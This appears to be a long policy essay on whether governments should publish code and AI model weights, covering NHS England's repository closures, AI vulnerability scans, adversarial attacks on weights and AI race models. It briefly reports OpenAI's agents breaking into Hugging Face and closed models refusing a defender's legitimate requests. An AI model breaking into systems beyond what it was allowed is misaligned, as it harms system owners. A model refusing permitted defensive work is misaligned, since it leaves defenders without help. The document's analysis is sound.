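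Hiding code can make attackers take longer to find flaws. Suppose an attacker would find a flaw after 20 days with the source code or 30 days without it, and the site's team will fix it on day 60. Hiding the code shortens the period of danger from 40 days to 30. But teams fix some flaws because an outsider read the code and reported them. If losing those reports delays the repair to day 75, the danger lasts 45 days, which is longer than if the code had been public. The argument over NHS England's code was largely about how much hiding it would delay attackers and how much it would delay repairs.

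### Why NHS England closed its repositories

Since 2017, British public bodies have generally had to publish the code they write, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. The government's Service Standard allows few exceptions. Teams may withhold some security code, such as fraud checks, and they may withhold code that would reveal a new policy until that policy is announced. Departments have their own versions of the rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Storing source code*, for example, makes all the ministry's code open by default.

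NHS England's commitment to open source was already weakening. In December 2025 it removed its open-source policy web pages and called this a routine clean-up. A source told Digital Health News that the real reasons were security concerns and a lack of staff to maintain the code (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*).

HSJ (2026), a magazine for health managers, reported that the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, had used the model to find flaws in open-source NHS software. The lab's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, alerted NHS England. He said the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect services the public uses, and that restricting access to the code would not improve security.

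On 29 April 2026, NHS England sent its staff a guidance note, SDLC-8. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the note's main rule, that all repositories "must be private by default" from 11 May. Teams that wanted to keep a repository public had until the end of 6 May to request an exemption. They had to show "an explicit and exceptional need" and get formal approval from the Engineering Board.

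NHS England gave two main reasons for the closure: public repositories can unintentionally disclose configuration details and design decisions, and new AI models can read code in bulk and draw inferences from it. The second reason is serious because a human attacker trying to learn how a booking system connects to patient records might have to read hundreds of repositories, while a model can search them all for links. NHS England also said the closure was temporary while it assessed the effect of the new models, and that it would still publish code where there was a clear need. A cautious official who had been warned of severe flaws and had no quick way to check everything could reasonably have wanted a pause. Saif Abed, a health security adviser, called it "a sensible temporary step", but said he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow.

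The order was much broader than those reasons required. Terence Eden, a former official who helped write the health service's open-source policies, published the story. He wrote in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that most of the repositories held datasets, guidance, research tools, internal tools and page designs that could not realistically cause a security incident. Eden has a stake in policies he helped create, but Linuxiac, a technology news site, similarly described one of the main NHS collections as mostly design kits, manuals, prototypes and accessibility material.

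Eden also offered the health service's Covid contact-tracing app as a counterexample. The service published the code as soon as the public could download the app. Millions of people installed it and hostile states had reason to study it, yet Eden says publication caused no security incidents. But the app had a capable team and close attention from ministers, so it is weak evidence about a thousand neglected repositories.

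His most practical objection was that the code had already been copied. He had helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish the copies. An attacker could therefore read the old code however quickly NHS England hid its own version. Hiding it would protect only later changes, so the benefit would start near zero and grow as the live software changed. This makes closure a poor emergency measure, even if it has merits as a lasting policy.

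### The Government Digital Service's answer

On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service, which sets digital standards for British departments, published guidance that rejected closing code by default, without naming NHS England. The guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, concedes that source code can speed up an attacker's analysis and that AI may increase the effect. But it argues that this advantage is usually small compared with whether the system has flaws at all and how fast its team can repair them. Attackers can also find flaws without the code, by probing the running service or taking apart compiled programs, and defenders can use the same AI tools to find them first.

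According to the guidance, a private repository can also give managers a false sense of security, and closure "can become a one-way door". Once nobody outside can see the code, a team may stop keeping it fit for publication, so reopening it takes more work as time passes. Publication is still harder to reverse, but temporary closures do tend to last.

To publish a repository and run the system behind it, a team must have at least:

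- a named owner and a plan for maintenance
- a contact for people who find flaws, and a procedure for handling their reports
- controls that keep passwords, keys and sensitive operational details out of the code
- evidence of secure design, such as giving each user and program no more access than it needs
- automatic checks for known flaws, outdated components and leaked credentials
- agreed deadlines for repairing serious flaws
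- clear labels on code that nobody maintains, with an owner for any service that still runs it.

If a team cannot meet this standard, its managers must pay for the missing staff or retire the system instead of hiding the code. This is sound advice for a department with money and time, but it is hard to follow for a health service that cannot switch off vaccination bookings because two engineers have left. Hiding the code may be weak protection, but it may also be the only protection available at short notice. The guidance has no provision for closing a repository briefly while a team repairs a known flaw, and NHS England would have had a stronger case if it had asked for one.

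A team that meets the standard may keep particular code private if it can write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication would add to the attacker's abilities, and a realistic path to harm. The exception must be narrow and time-limited, and someone must reapprove it periodically.

An air force could apply this test to its vehicle recogniser, with an army that wants to hide its lorries as the attacker. Publishing the alert settings would give the army the exact confidence score at which the program raises an alarm, and the army could adjust its camouflage until the lorries scored just below it. That is a realistic path to harm, so the settings qualify. The code that loads the pictures does not, because publishing it would create no comparable path. The test is stricter than the American memorandum's standard of "identifiable" risk because the harm must come from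 what publication adds.

The guidance is less convincing as evidence because it attributes its central claim, that existing flaws and slow repairs matter most, to "user research" and gives no figures. NHS England also published no threat model, according to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for the Open Source Security Foundation in which Kimmich and John criticise the closures.

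### The state of the withdrawals in November 2026

The number of repositories that NHS England closed is uncertain. *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Eden, 2026) put it at nearly 200 in May. Kimmich and John found estimates ranging from nearly 200 to more than 850 by 17 May. The undated page *NHS England*, in an independent catalogue of British public-sector code, lists 1,287 repositories, only 371 of them active.

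The most recent figures come from the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for governments to publish the code they pay for. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, written for the foundation on 23 November, Näder (2026) reported that at least 152 repositories in four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September, and that about a third of those organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. His source is a list of deleted repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The counts come from a campaigner and have not been independently confirmed, and teams may have deleted or moved some repositories for unrelated reasons. A third of the 1,287 repositories in the catalogue would be about 430, but the catalogue covers nine GitHub organisations rather than four, so the actual number is probably lower.

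Six months after NHS England called its rule temporary, Näder saw no sign that it had reversed the rule. The Government Digital Service had evidently not persuaded it to do so. Kimmich and John point out that NHS England has considerable independence from central government and that the common standards are enforced inconsistently.

He says the withdrawn material includes code for vaccination and screening services, and code that analysts use to produce health statistics. An attacker might break into a screening service, but a script that calculates waiting times usually isn't part of a public service. Hiding the script protects little, and it stops people outside the NHS from checking how the published figures were calculated.

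### What AI found in British government code

In 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the digital ministry and the national cyber agency, gave teams from nine organisations access to leading AI models for a month to search public repositories for weaknesses. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, some critical, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding, excluding the cost of the staff who checked them. Some findings concerned weaknesses that departments already knew about. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

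This trial supports both sides. The models traced weaknesses from one service into another, which older scanners can't do. This is very close to what NHS England feared. But the code was already public, so departments could give it to AI companies with almost no further review, which helped defenders work faster too.

One of the critical flaws also complicates the claim that publishing code does not create weaknesses. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change in a public repository, and the repository's automatic tools would run part of it as code. The team had set up those tools incorrectly, but an outsider could not have posted the comment in a private repository.

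Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane ran a separate scan on a laptop with commercially available Claude models. He examined 349 repositories from 33 public bodies and found problems in about two-thirds of them, including more than 100 serious flaws. "It's all daft stuff," he said, in remarks ITPro took from WIRED. In the worst case, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles land-use decisions, had left a credential in a public repository for 18 months. Anyone who found it could read and change files across the organisation. The Inspectorate says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report and that nobody took any data.

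In Kerckhoffs's terms, the Inspectorate had published the key along with the design. A private repository would have kept the credential from strangers, so this is good evidence for NHS England's worry about unintended disclosure, but weaker evidence for its remedy, because automatic checks can catch many leaked credentials before publication. Closing the repository would not have helped the Scottish government's open-data portal, which sent an administrator's key to every visitor's browser as part of the page, according to Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026). Nesbitt-Smith called closing repositories without first fixing the faults the "worst scenario", since attackers probably have copies already.

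In December the government confirmed that its AI trials had found a larger total, more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*. Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI*, cites parliamentary papers that give 1,352 flaws in 548 repositories, an average of about two and a half each. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just ordered a review of government cyber defences after signs that someone had used AI tools to attack the Department for Work and Pensions. iTnews reports no link between that attack and published code.

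The tools are also improving quickly. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a preview version of Mythos helped to identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had found 22. The comparison is rough, because the severity of the 271 is unknown and the two searches may have differed in effort. (DARPA's contest systems also worked from source code.)

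None of these exercises measured how much source code helps an attacker, so NHS England's fear and the Government Digital Service's word "modestly" are both informed guesses. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same model against the same service with and without the code, then compare how long it took and what it missed. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans to scan closed code next, but its teams will presumably read that code from the inside, so they will learn how many flaws private repositories contain, not how hard those flaws are for outsiders to find. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Greenwich review for the government, screened 14,561 academic records and kept 43. It reported significant gaps in the research, particularly on how developers of open-source AI manage security.

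### Why model weights are different

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, such as web pages, databases and code that loads pictures. The British guidance applies to those parts as it would to a booking site. It does not discuss model weights, and two of its main assumptions hold less well for weights.

Source code gives an attacker only a small advantage, but weights can give a large one to somebody who wants to fool a model. A very simple recogniser might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, add up the results and report a lorry if the total is high enough. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.01 without knowing the weights will typically move the total by only about 0.01 (√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the total,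 which then falls by 1 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times as far.

Real models are more complicated, but anyone who has the weights can calculate a similar direction for them. Without the weights, an attacker has to send the model many test pictures, or practise on a similar public model and hope that the trick also works on the target. Researchers have known since 2013 that models can be fooled this way, and they have found ways to make it harder but no general fix. Designers of image models mostly can't yet meet Kerckhoffs's standard as cipher designers can, so keeping weights secret protects these models more than keeping code secret protects a well-run website.

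The second assumption is that a team can repair a fault quickly after finding it. An engineer who finds a flaw in a booking site can often change a few lines and install the new version the same day. If an image-recognition model classifies lorries under camouflage netting as bushes, the fault is in its weights rather than in a line of code. The team has to collect pictures of such lorries, retrain the model and check that it has not become worse at something else. It then has to install the new weights on aircraft that may be abroad, offline or waiting for a safety certificate. An enemy who learned of the weakness on the first day could exploit it for months.

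The three-part test for exceptions still works here, but the result depends on the model. A model that sorts letters on an agency's own servers, where staff can replace it overnight, may not qualify for secrecy, but a recogniser on board an aircraft probably does. The air force should still give its own testers the weights and have them attack the model as an enemy would, because an aircraft carrying the weights can crash in hostile territory. If that happens, the exception should expire early, and the air force should replace the model as soon as it can.

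## Does published AI code help attackers and rivals more than defenders?

An enemy who recovers a recognition model's weights from a crashed aircraft can look for ways to fool the model, and can also run it on his own drones to find the other side's lorries. Publishing the model gives everyone the same capability at once, including researchers and relief agencies who would use it well. The effect on security depends on whether publication helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people who can prevent it.

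### The argument over GPT-2

Much of the debate goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full weights because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories. Over the next nine months it released progressively larger versions, and called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Security researchers use the term "responsible disclosure" for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

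By August, two people from a master's programme at Brown University had built a similar model and put it online. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was pointless because a malicious person could do the same. The demonstration was only partly convincing, because OpenAI had already published a paper describing the model and the copy still took six months. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

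Companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and their reasons are shifting from safety reviews to commercial judgement, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

### Who gains from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted that people on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security. They set out to list the conditions under which those arguments hold.

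How much publication helps attackers depends first on what they would have learned anyway, either by discovering the method themselves or by getting it from other attackers. A foreign intelligence service may employ researchers who could discover it, but a gang of fraudsters probably doesn't. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want publishers to consider everyone who might misuse the work, not only the most capable.

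The effect of publishing also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice the publication, understand it and supply whatever else they need, such as money, equipment or further engineering. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, who can study a detector's design to learn how to avoid it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a group the paper places in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on which part of an AI system is published. A new idea mostly helps strong research teams that were close to finding it, code helps people who could not have written it from a written description, and weights help those who cannot afford the training. If an air force published its vehicle-recognition system, a major power would probably learn little, and an armed group with no programmers could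 do little with it, but a middling army with good programmers and no labelled images would gain a lot.

Defenders, too, may already know what is published or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many more people would work on a remedy as a result, whether a good remedy exists, and whether it would reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can repair the site for all its users at once, but a new kind of door lock protects only the buildings where it is installed.

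Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse. They leave out economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight, any of which could justify publishing even when it makes security slightly worse.

### Marginal risk and the next publisher

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defense of risky publications, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons that way, all of them publish, and each can truthfully say that it made little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

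In a 2024 paper on open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that each release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing tools such as web search. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison, and so could not show how much danger the models added.

A government can partly reconcile the two views. It can't recall what foreign companies have already published, so it should count that as part of the existing risk. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this downloadable Chinese model never refused to help in ten tests of building attacks on software. An American agency that wanted to publish a weaker flaw-finding model should compare it with GLM-5.2 rather than assume no such models exist. But the agency should be much more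 sceptical of a prediction that someone else will publish later, especially if the prediction is about another American agency, because the government can make a rule for both.

### Why fixes are harder to find in AI

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because engineers can usually write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with fields where publication helps defenders much less. Some viruses have no vaccine, however much scientists know about them. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better bunkers against a nuclear attack. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

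They think AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because it can imitate people and so interfere with how people deal with one another. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone and obtain a payment. They exploited the fact that people recognise colleagues by their voices, which no software update can change.

Software that detects AI-made material offers defenders only partial protection. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover that wrote fake news and could also help to detect it. When they used a detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many such articles. A detector for fake voices would have to monitor ordinary telephone calls, and would sometimes flag a real person's voice as fake.

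Another reason publication may teach defenders less in AI than in software security is that the defender is often a large technology company whose own AI researchers are among the people most likely to find the idea unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

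The argument is persuasive for fake voices and text, though it rests on reasoning and examples, not on any measurement of harm. It applies less well to AI that finds software flaws, such as the systems from DARPA's contest, because defenders can fix those flaws with ordinary patches. But patching is becoming less reliable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive them, which gives attackers a head start. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

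### Léveillé's case for publishing military algorithms

Léveillé, who had spent nearly a decade working on AI for defence research programmes, was far more optimistic about openness. In *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (2019), he urged the Pentagon to publish its algorithms and some of its data.

Only a few rich states work on hypersonic missiles, he argued, so one of them can get well ahead in secret. AI advances through a large public community that shares its code, so the best teams get similar results. He called this the "AI competition hypothesis" and supported it with results from two contests. In the 2017 ImageNet challenge, where programs identify objects in photographs, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate. In a contest to fool image-recognition programs, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%.

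Léveillé inferred that a secret government team was unlikely to do much better than public teams. If so, a rival that copied the Pentagon's algorithm would gain little over what it could already download. A rival that tried to defeat the algorithm would do little better than outside researchers, so the Pentagon should let those researchers attack it first and then strengthen it.

Both contests leave room for doubt. The entrants had access to much the same published work, and no secret team took part, so the results don't show what such a team could have achieved. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. A program with 98% accuracy scores only three points higher than one with 95%, but makes less than half as many mistakes.

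### How far behind open models were in 2026

Researchers now measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They take the best downloadable model and look for the date when a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI has done this for general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did it for hacking and related skills. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index of general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

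| Who measured | When in 2026 | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days |

These figures broadly support Léveillé on timing, since followers were only months behind. The true gap is probably longer, because companies keep some of their best models private and open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka's 93 days refers to a Chinese model, while the best American open model was 177 days behind.

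A gap of a few months can still be a large gap in ability. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came out about two months earlier:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

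In the first two rows, as in Léveillé's contests, both models scored near the top of the scale. On the harder tests, the closed model scored about twice as high or more. If a state had owned Mythos Preview and published its weights, rivals would have saved only some months of work, but during those months they would have had a much better tool for breaking into computers.

Few states own anything comparable, and for the general methods in most state-developed AI Léveillé's advice still looks sound.

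### When the state is ahead or the secret lies elsewhere

Léveillé made an exception for a government that was well ahead of everyone else, but thought this unlikely. It has happened among companies. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. (Outsiders took six and 16 years to match the two cryptographic secrets described earlier.)

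Rivals might also find it harder to catch up with a secret state model than with a company's, because nobody outside government could query it and train another model on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories have gained a lot from this practice, known as distillation, though several of them deny it. It adds that tighter controls on distillation and chips could widen their lag to nine months.

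The clustering argument also concerns algorithms and has little bearing on data. If two teams train the same published algorithm, one on 500 public pictures of lorries under netting and the other on 50,000 secret ones, the second team's recogniser will probably find many more lorries. A rival that obtained the secret pictures could gain far more than one that obtained the code.

Léveillé accepted that military data is different but still favoured releasing some of it. He argued that publication would draw talented outsiders to the Pentagon's problems, and that a rival would still have to fit the resulting model to its own cameras, hardware and tactics. He suggested releasing only part of a dataset, or a slightly altered version. This is reasonable for ordinary aerial photographs. Releasing labelled targets is harder to reconcile with his own view that the intended use of a technology needs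 more protection than its technical details, because the labels show what the military is looking for.

His proposed test of the hypothesis is more useful. Before deciding whether to publish the recogniser's code, an air force could give outside teams a similar task, using public pictures, and see how close they came to matching the recogniser in three months. If they matched it, publishing the code would give away little. But if the air force's interest in netting was secret, it would have to disguise the task.

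Patrick McSpadden, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, has since argued, similarly, that thousands of firms and universities building on open models will help the American military more than any single closed model. He too makes exceptions for sensitive intelligence sources, advanced weapons and strategic planning. But he mostly discusses models the military would adopt from others, so his argument applies only indirectly to what the military should publish.

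### Weighing a head start against a remedy

Suppose that publishing a program would give attackers a capability *d* months earlier than they would otherwise have it, and that they would use it to do *a* dollars of harm each month. Publication would also give defenders a remedy *f* months earlier, preventing *b* dollars of harm each month. On security grounds alone, withholding the program is better when *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *f*.

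In this example, which uses invented figures, an agency has a program that finds a new kind of software flaw. Attackers who had it would do $10 million of harm a month, and a remedy would prevent $8 million of that. If the agency keeps the program secret, attackers eventually find the method themselves and use it for three months before anybody notices. Publication gives attackers the method d months sooner. Defenders need the same time to build a remedy whether they learn of the method from a publication or from an attack, so publication brings the remedy forward by f = d + 3 months.

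| Attackers would find it themselves after | Harm the remedy stops each month | Harm added by publishing (a × d) | Harm averted by publishing (b × f) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $8 million | $180 million | $168 million | Withhold |
| 12 months | $8 million | $120 million | $120 million | Either |
| 6 months | $8 million | $60 million | $72 million | Publish |
| 6 months | $5 million | $60 million | $45 million | Withhold |

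Publishing becomes the better choice when rediscovery takes less than a year, because secrecy then delays attacks very little, and the three months of unnoticed attacks outweigh the benefit of that delay. The last row shows why Shevlane and Dafoe care so much about remedies. If the remedy stops only half the harm, withholding is better even when rediscovery takes six months.

A remedy can't stop more harm than the capability causes, so b is never larger than a in this example. Publishing can be the better choice only if it saves defenders more months than it saves attackers. That happens when attackers would otherwise find the method first and use it without being noticed. If defenders would notice the first attack immediately, the agency would never do better by publishing.

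An agency won't know a or b precisely, but it can roughly estimate d. For a general-purpose model, the gap between open and closed models is a sensible starting point. An agency whose program is about as good as the best closed models might assume six months, while one that has found something nobody else seems to be looking for should assume much longer.

The agency could also give the program privately to the people who would build the remedy. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a similar period of preparation, when defenders can use the strongest closed systems before attackers can get comparable ones without safeguards. If the defenders finish the remedy before attackers find the method, the agency gets most of the benefit of publishing and avoids most of the harm. This works only as long as every recipient keeps the program private.

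### The unilateralist's curse

Each additional party that holds a secret is one more that might publish it. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone and the others can't undo it. The party that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act.

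Suppose five allied governments hold a model's weights and publishing them would be a mistake. Each government considers the question carefully but has an independent 10% chance of deciding wrongly. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten governments, the chance that at least one publishes would be 65%.

If all five allies relied on the same mistaken intelligence report, their errors would not be independent. They would tend to be wrong together, and the risk would be closer to 10%. The allies could also agree that nobody publishes without a majority. At least three of the five would then have to make the same mistake, which has a probability under 1% if their errors are independent. But a single state that refuses to cooperate can defeat the agreement, as Szilard found when Joliot-Curie's team declined to join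 his pact to withhold fission research.

The same arithmetic can also lead to too much secrecy. Suppose a program should be published, but five officials must each approve it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. There is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks the release. This is probably the more common problem inside a single government, because a programme manager, a lawyer and a security reviewer may each be able to stop a release, but none can publish alone.

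### What too much secrecy costs

Wrongly keeping code secret is harder to notice than wrongly publishing it, because nobody can point to the attack that a published tool would have prevented. Secrecy held back defence research that Léveillé worked on, because it restricted outside collaboration. Public projects also help an agency recruit.

Secrecy can also let false rumours spread. In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers an AI-made discovery about the mathematics behind some new encryption standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that the widely used RSA method had been broken. Anthropic then published the papers, and a group of outside experts found no practical break in any standard in use (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption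 Algorithms Are Put to*). A short private review was still sensible, since the answer could have been worse, but a longer review gives rumours more time to spread.

Restrictions can also hamper defenders directly. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to RedMonk's account in @IT, and Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face had engineers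 who could use a downloaded model during an attack, and few hospitals have such staff.

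## How does secrecy affect safety in a race between states?

A powerful program can do unintended harm, and a state hurrying to finish before a rival may skip the tests that would have prevented it. How much testing a state thinks it has time for depends partly on what it knows about the rival, so secrecy can affect safety even if nobody misuses the program. Most of the theory concerns AI far more capable than a vehicle recogniser. It assumes a system so powerful that whoever builds it first gains a huge advantage, and so dangerous that a failure would hurt every country.

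### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build such a system. The teams could be companies or states. The model has four main quantities:

- Capability. Each team has a fixed level of skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*. Each team chooses a level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). If the team wins, *s* is also the probability that its system works without a disaster.
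- Score. This is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- Enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners on safety. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little, but if µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a skilled one.

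The states' choices depend on what they know. Suppose two states have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that can take any value up to 2, and the stronger state has a capability of 1.5.

If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a state's chance of winning by half a point. But the state would win half of all races anyway, and in those races the cut would make a disaster one point more likely, which cancels out the gain.

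If each state knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. The stronger state chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25% whoever the rival is.

If each state knows both its own capability and its rival's, the weaker one knows it will lose if it takes precautions. It considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it takes none. The stronger state can then stay ahead only if its own precautions slow it by no more than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level can be at most 0.2.

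| What the states know | Disaster risk, rival close behind (1.5 against 1.3) | Disaster risk, rival far behind (1.5 against 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability only | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% |

Knowing the rival's capability therefore helps when the gap is wide and does great harm when it is narrow. Which effect is larger on average depends on µ and on enmity. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these averages for two teams:

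| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When µ doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls to a quarter of its previous level if each state knows only its own capability, but only to about half if each also knows the other's. When states know only their own capability, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means both states must be weak. When they know both, a disaster is likely even between two strong states if their capabilities are close.

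The last row is an exception because sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer when skill matters little and the rivals don't hate each other. The paper's abstract mentions only that information increases the danger, and people who cite the paper for the general claim that secrecy is safer leave out part of the result.

The "nothing known" column is also of little practical use, because a government cannot choose to be ignorant of what its own laboratories can do. It can choose only between the other two columns.

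These figures depend on several assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, which makes a near tie so dangerous. More safety always means less speed. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Capabilities stay fixed, so no state can catch up by reading a rival's papers or stealing its code. The states also can't negotiate. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for a real AI race, so the percentages illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

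### What changes when luck can decide the race

Research is less predictable than that, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let luck affect who wins. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

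Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), not enmity, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model approaches the 2013 model.

When decisiveness is low, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so states mostly don't do it. Low decisiveness makes the most difference between close rivals who know each other's capabilities, because when decisiveness is high, a small extra effort can decide a nearly tied race. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does unless decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, when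 it makes the race more dangerous.

In a model where the loser can also cause a disaster by running dangerous tests, both states take fewer precautions than in one where only the winner can. Each state benefits less from its own care and suffers from the other's carelessness.

It is hard to tell whether decisiveness would be high or low in an AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology refines an existing one. By that reasoning, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and become more dangerous as states neared their goal. But a state can't easily make its capabilities secret again after years of publishing them.

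Their historical cases illustrate the model better than they test it. The most convincing is the missile race of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Soviet secrecy made the boast believable, so the United States built missiles as fast as it could, even though it was actually ahead. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, yet it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

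They contrast this with the space race, in which the Soviet Union showed its actual ability by launching Sputnik. The United States was close behind and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. The Americans therefore sped up both when they couldn't see their rival's true ability and when they could.

South Africa's secret nuclear weapons are a weaker case. Emery-Xu and colleagues class them as an example of secrecy keeping a race between close competitors calm. But neither superpower was racing South Africa, and both could have built many times as many bombs. The missile race also fits the theory imperfectly, because the main danger was the number of missiles rather than an accident during their development.

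### Publishing a capability, a safety method or the size of a lead

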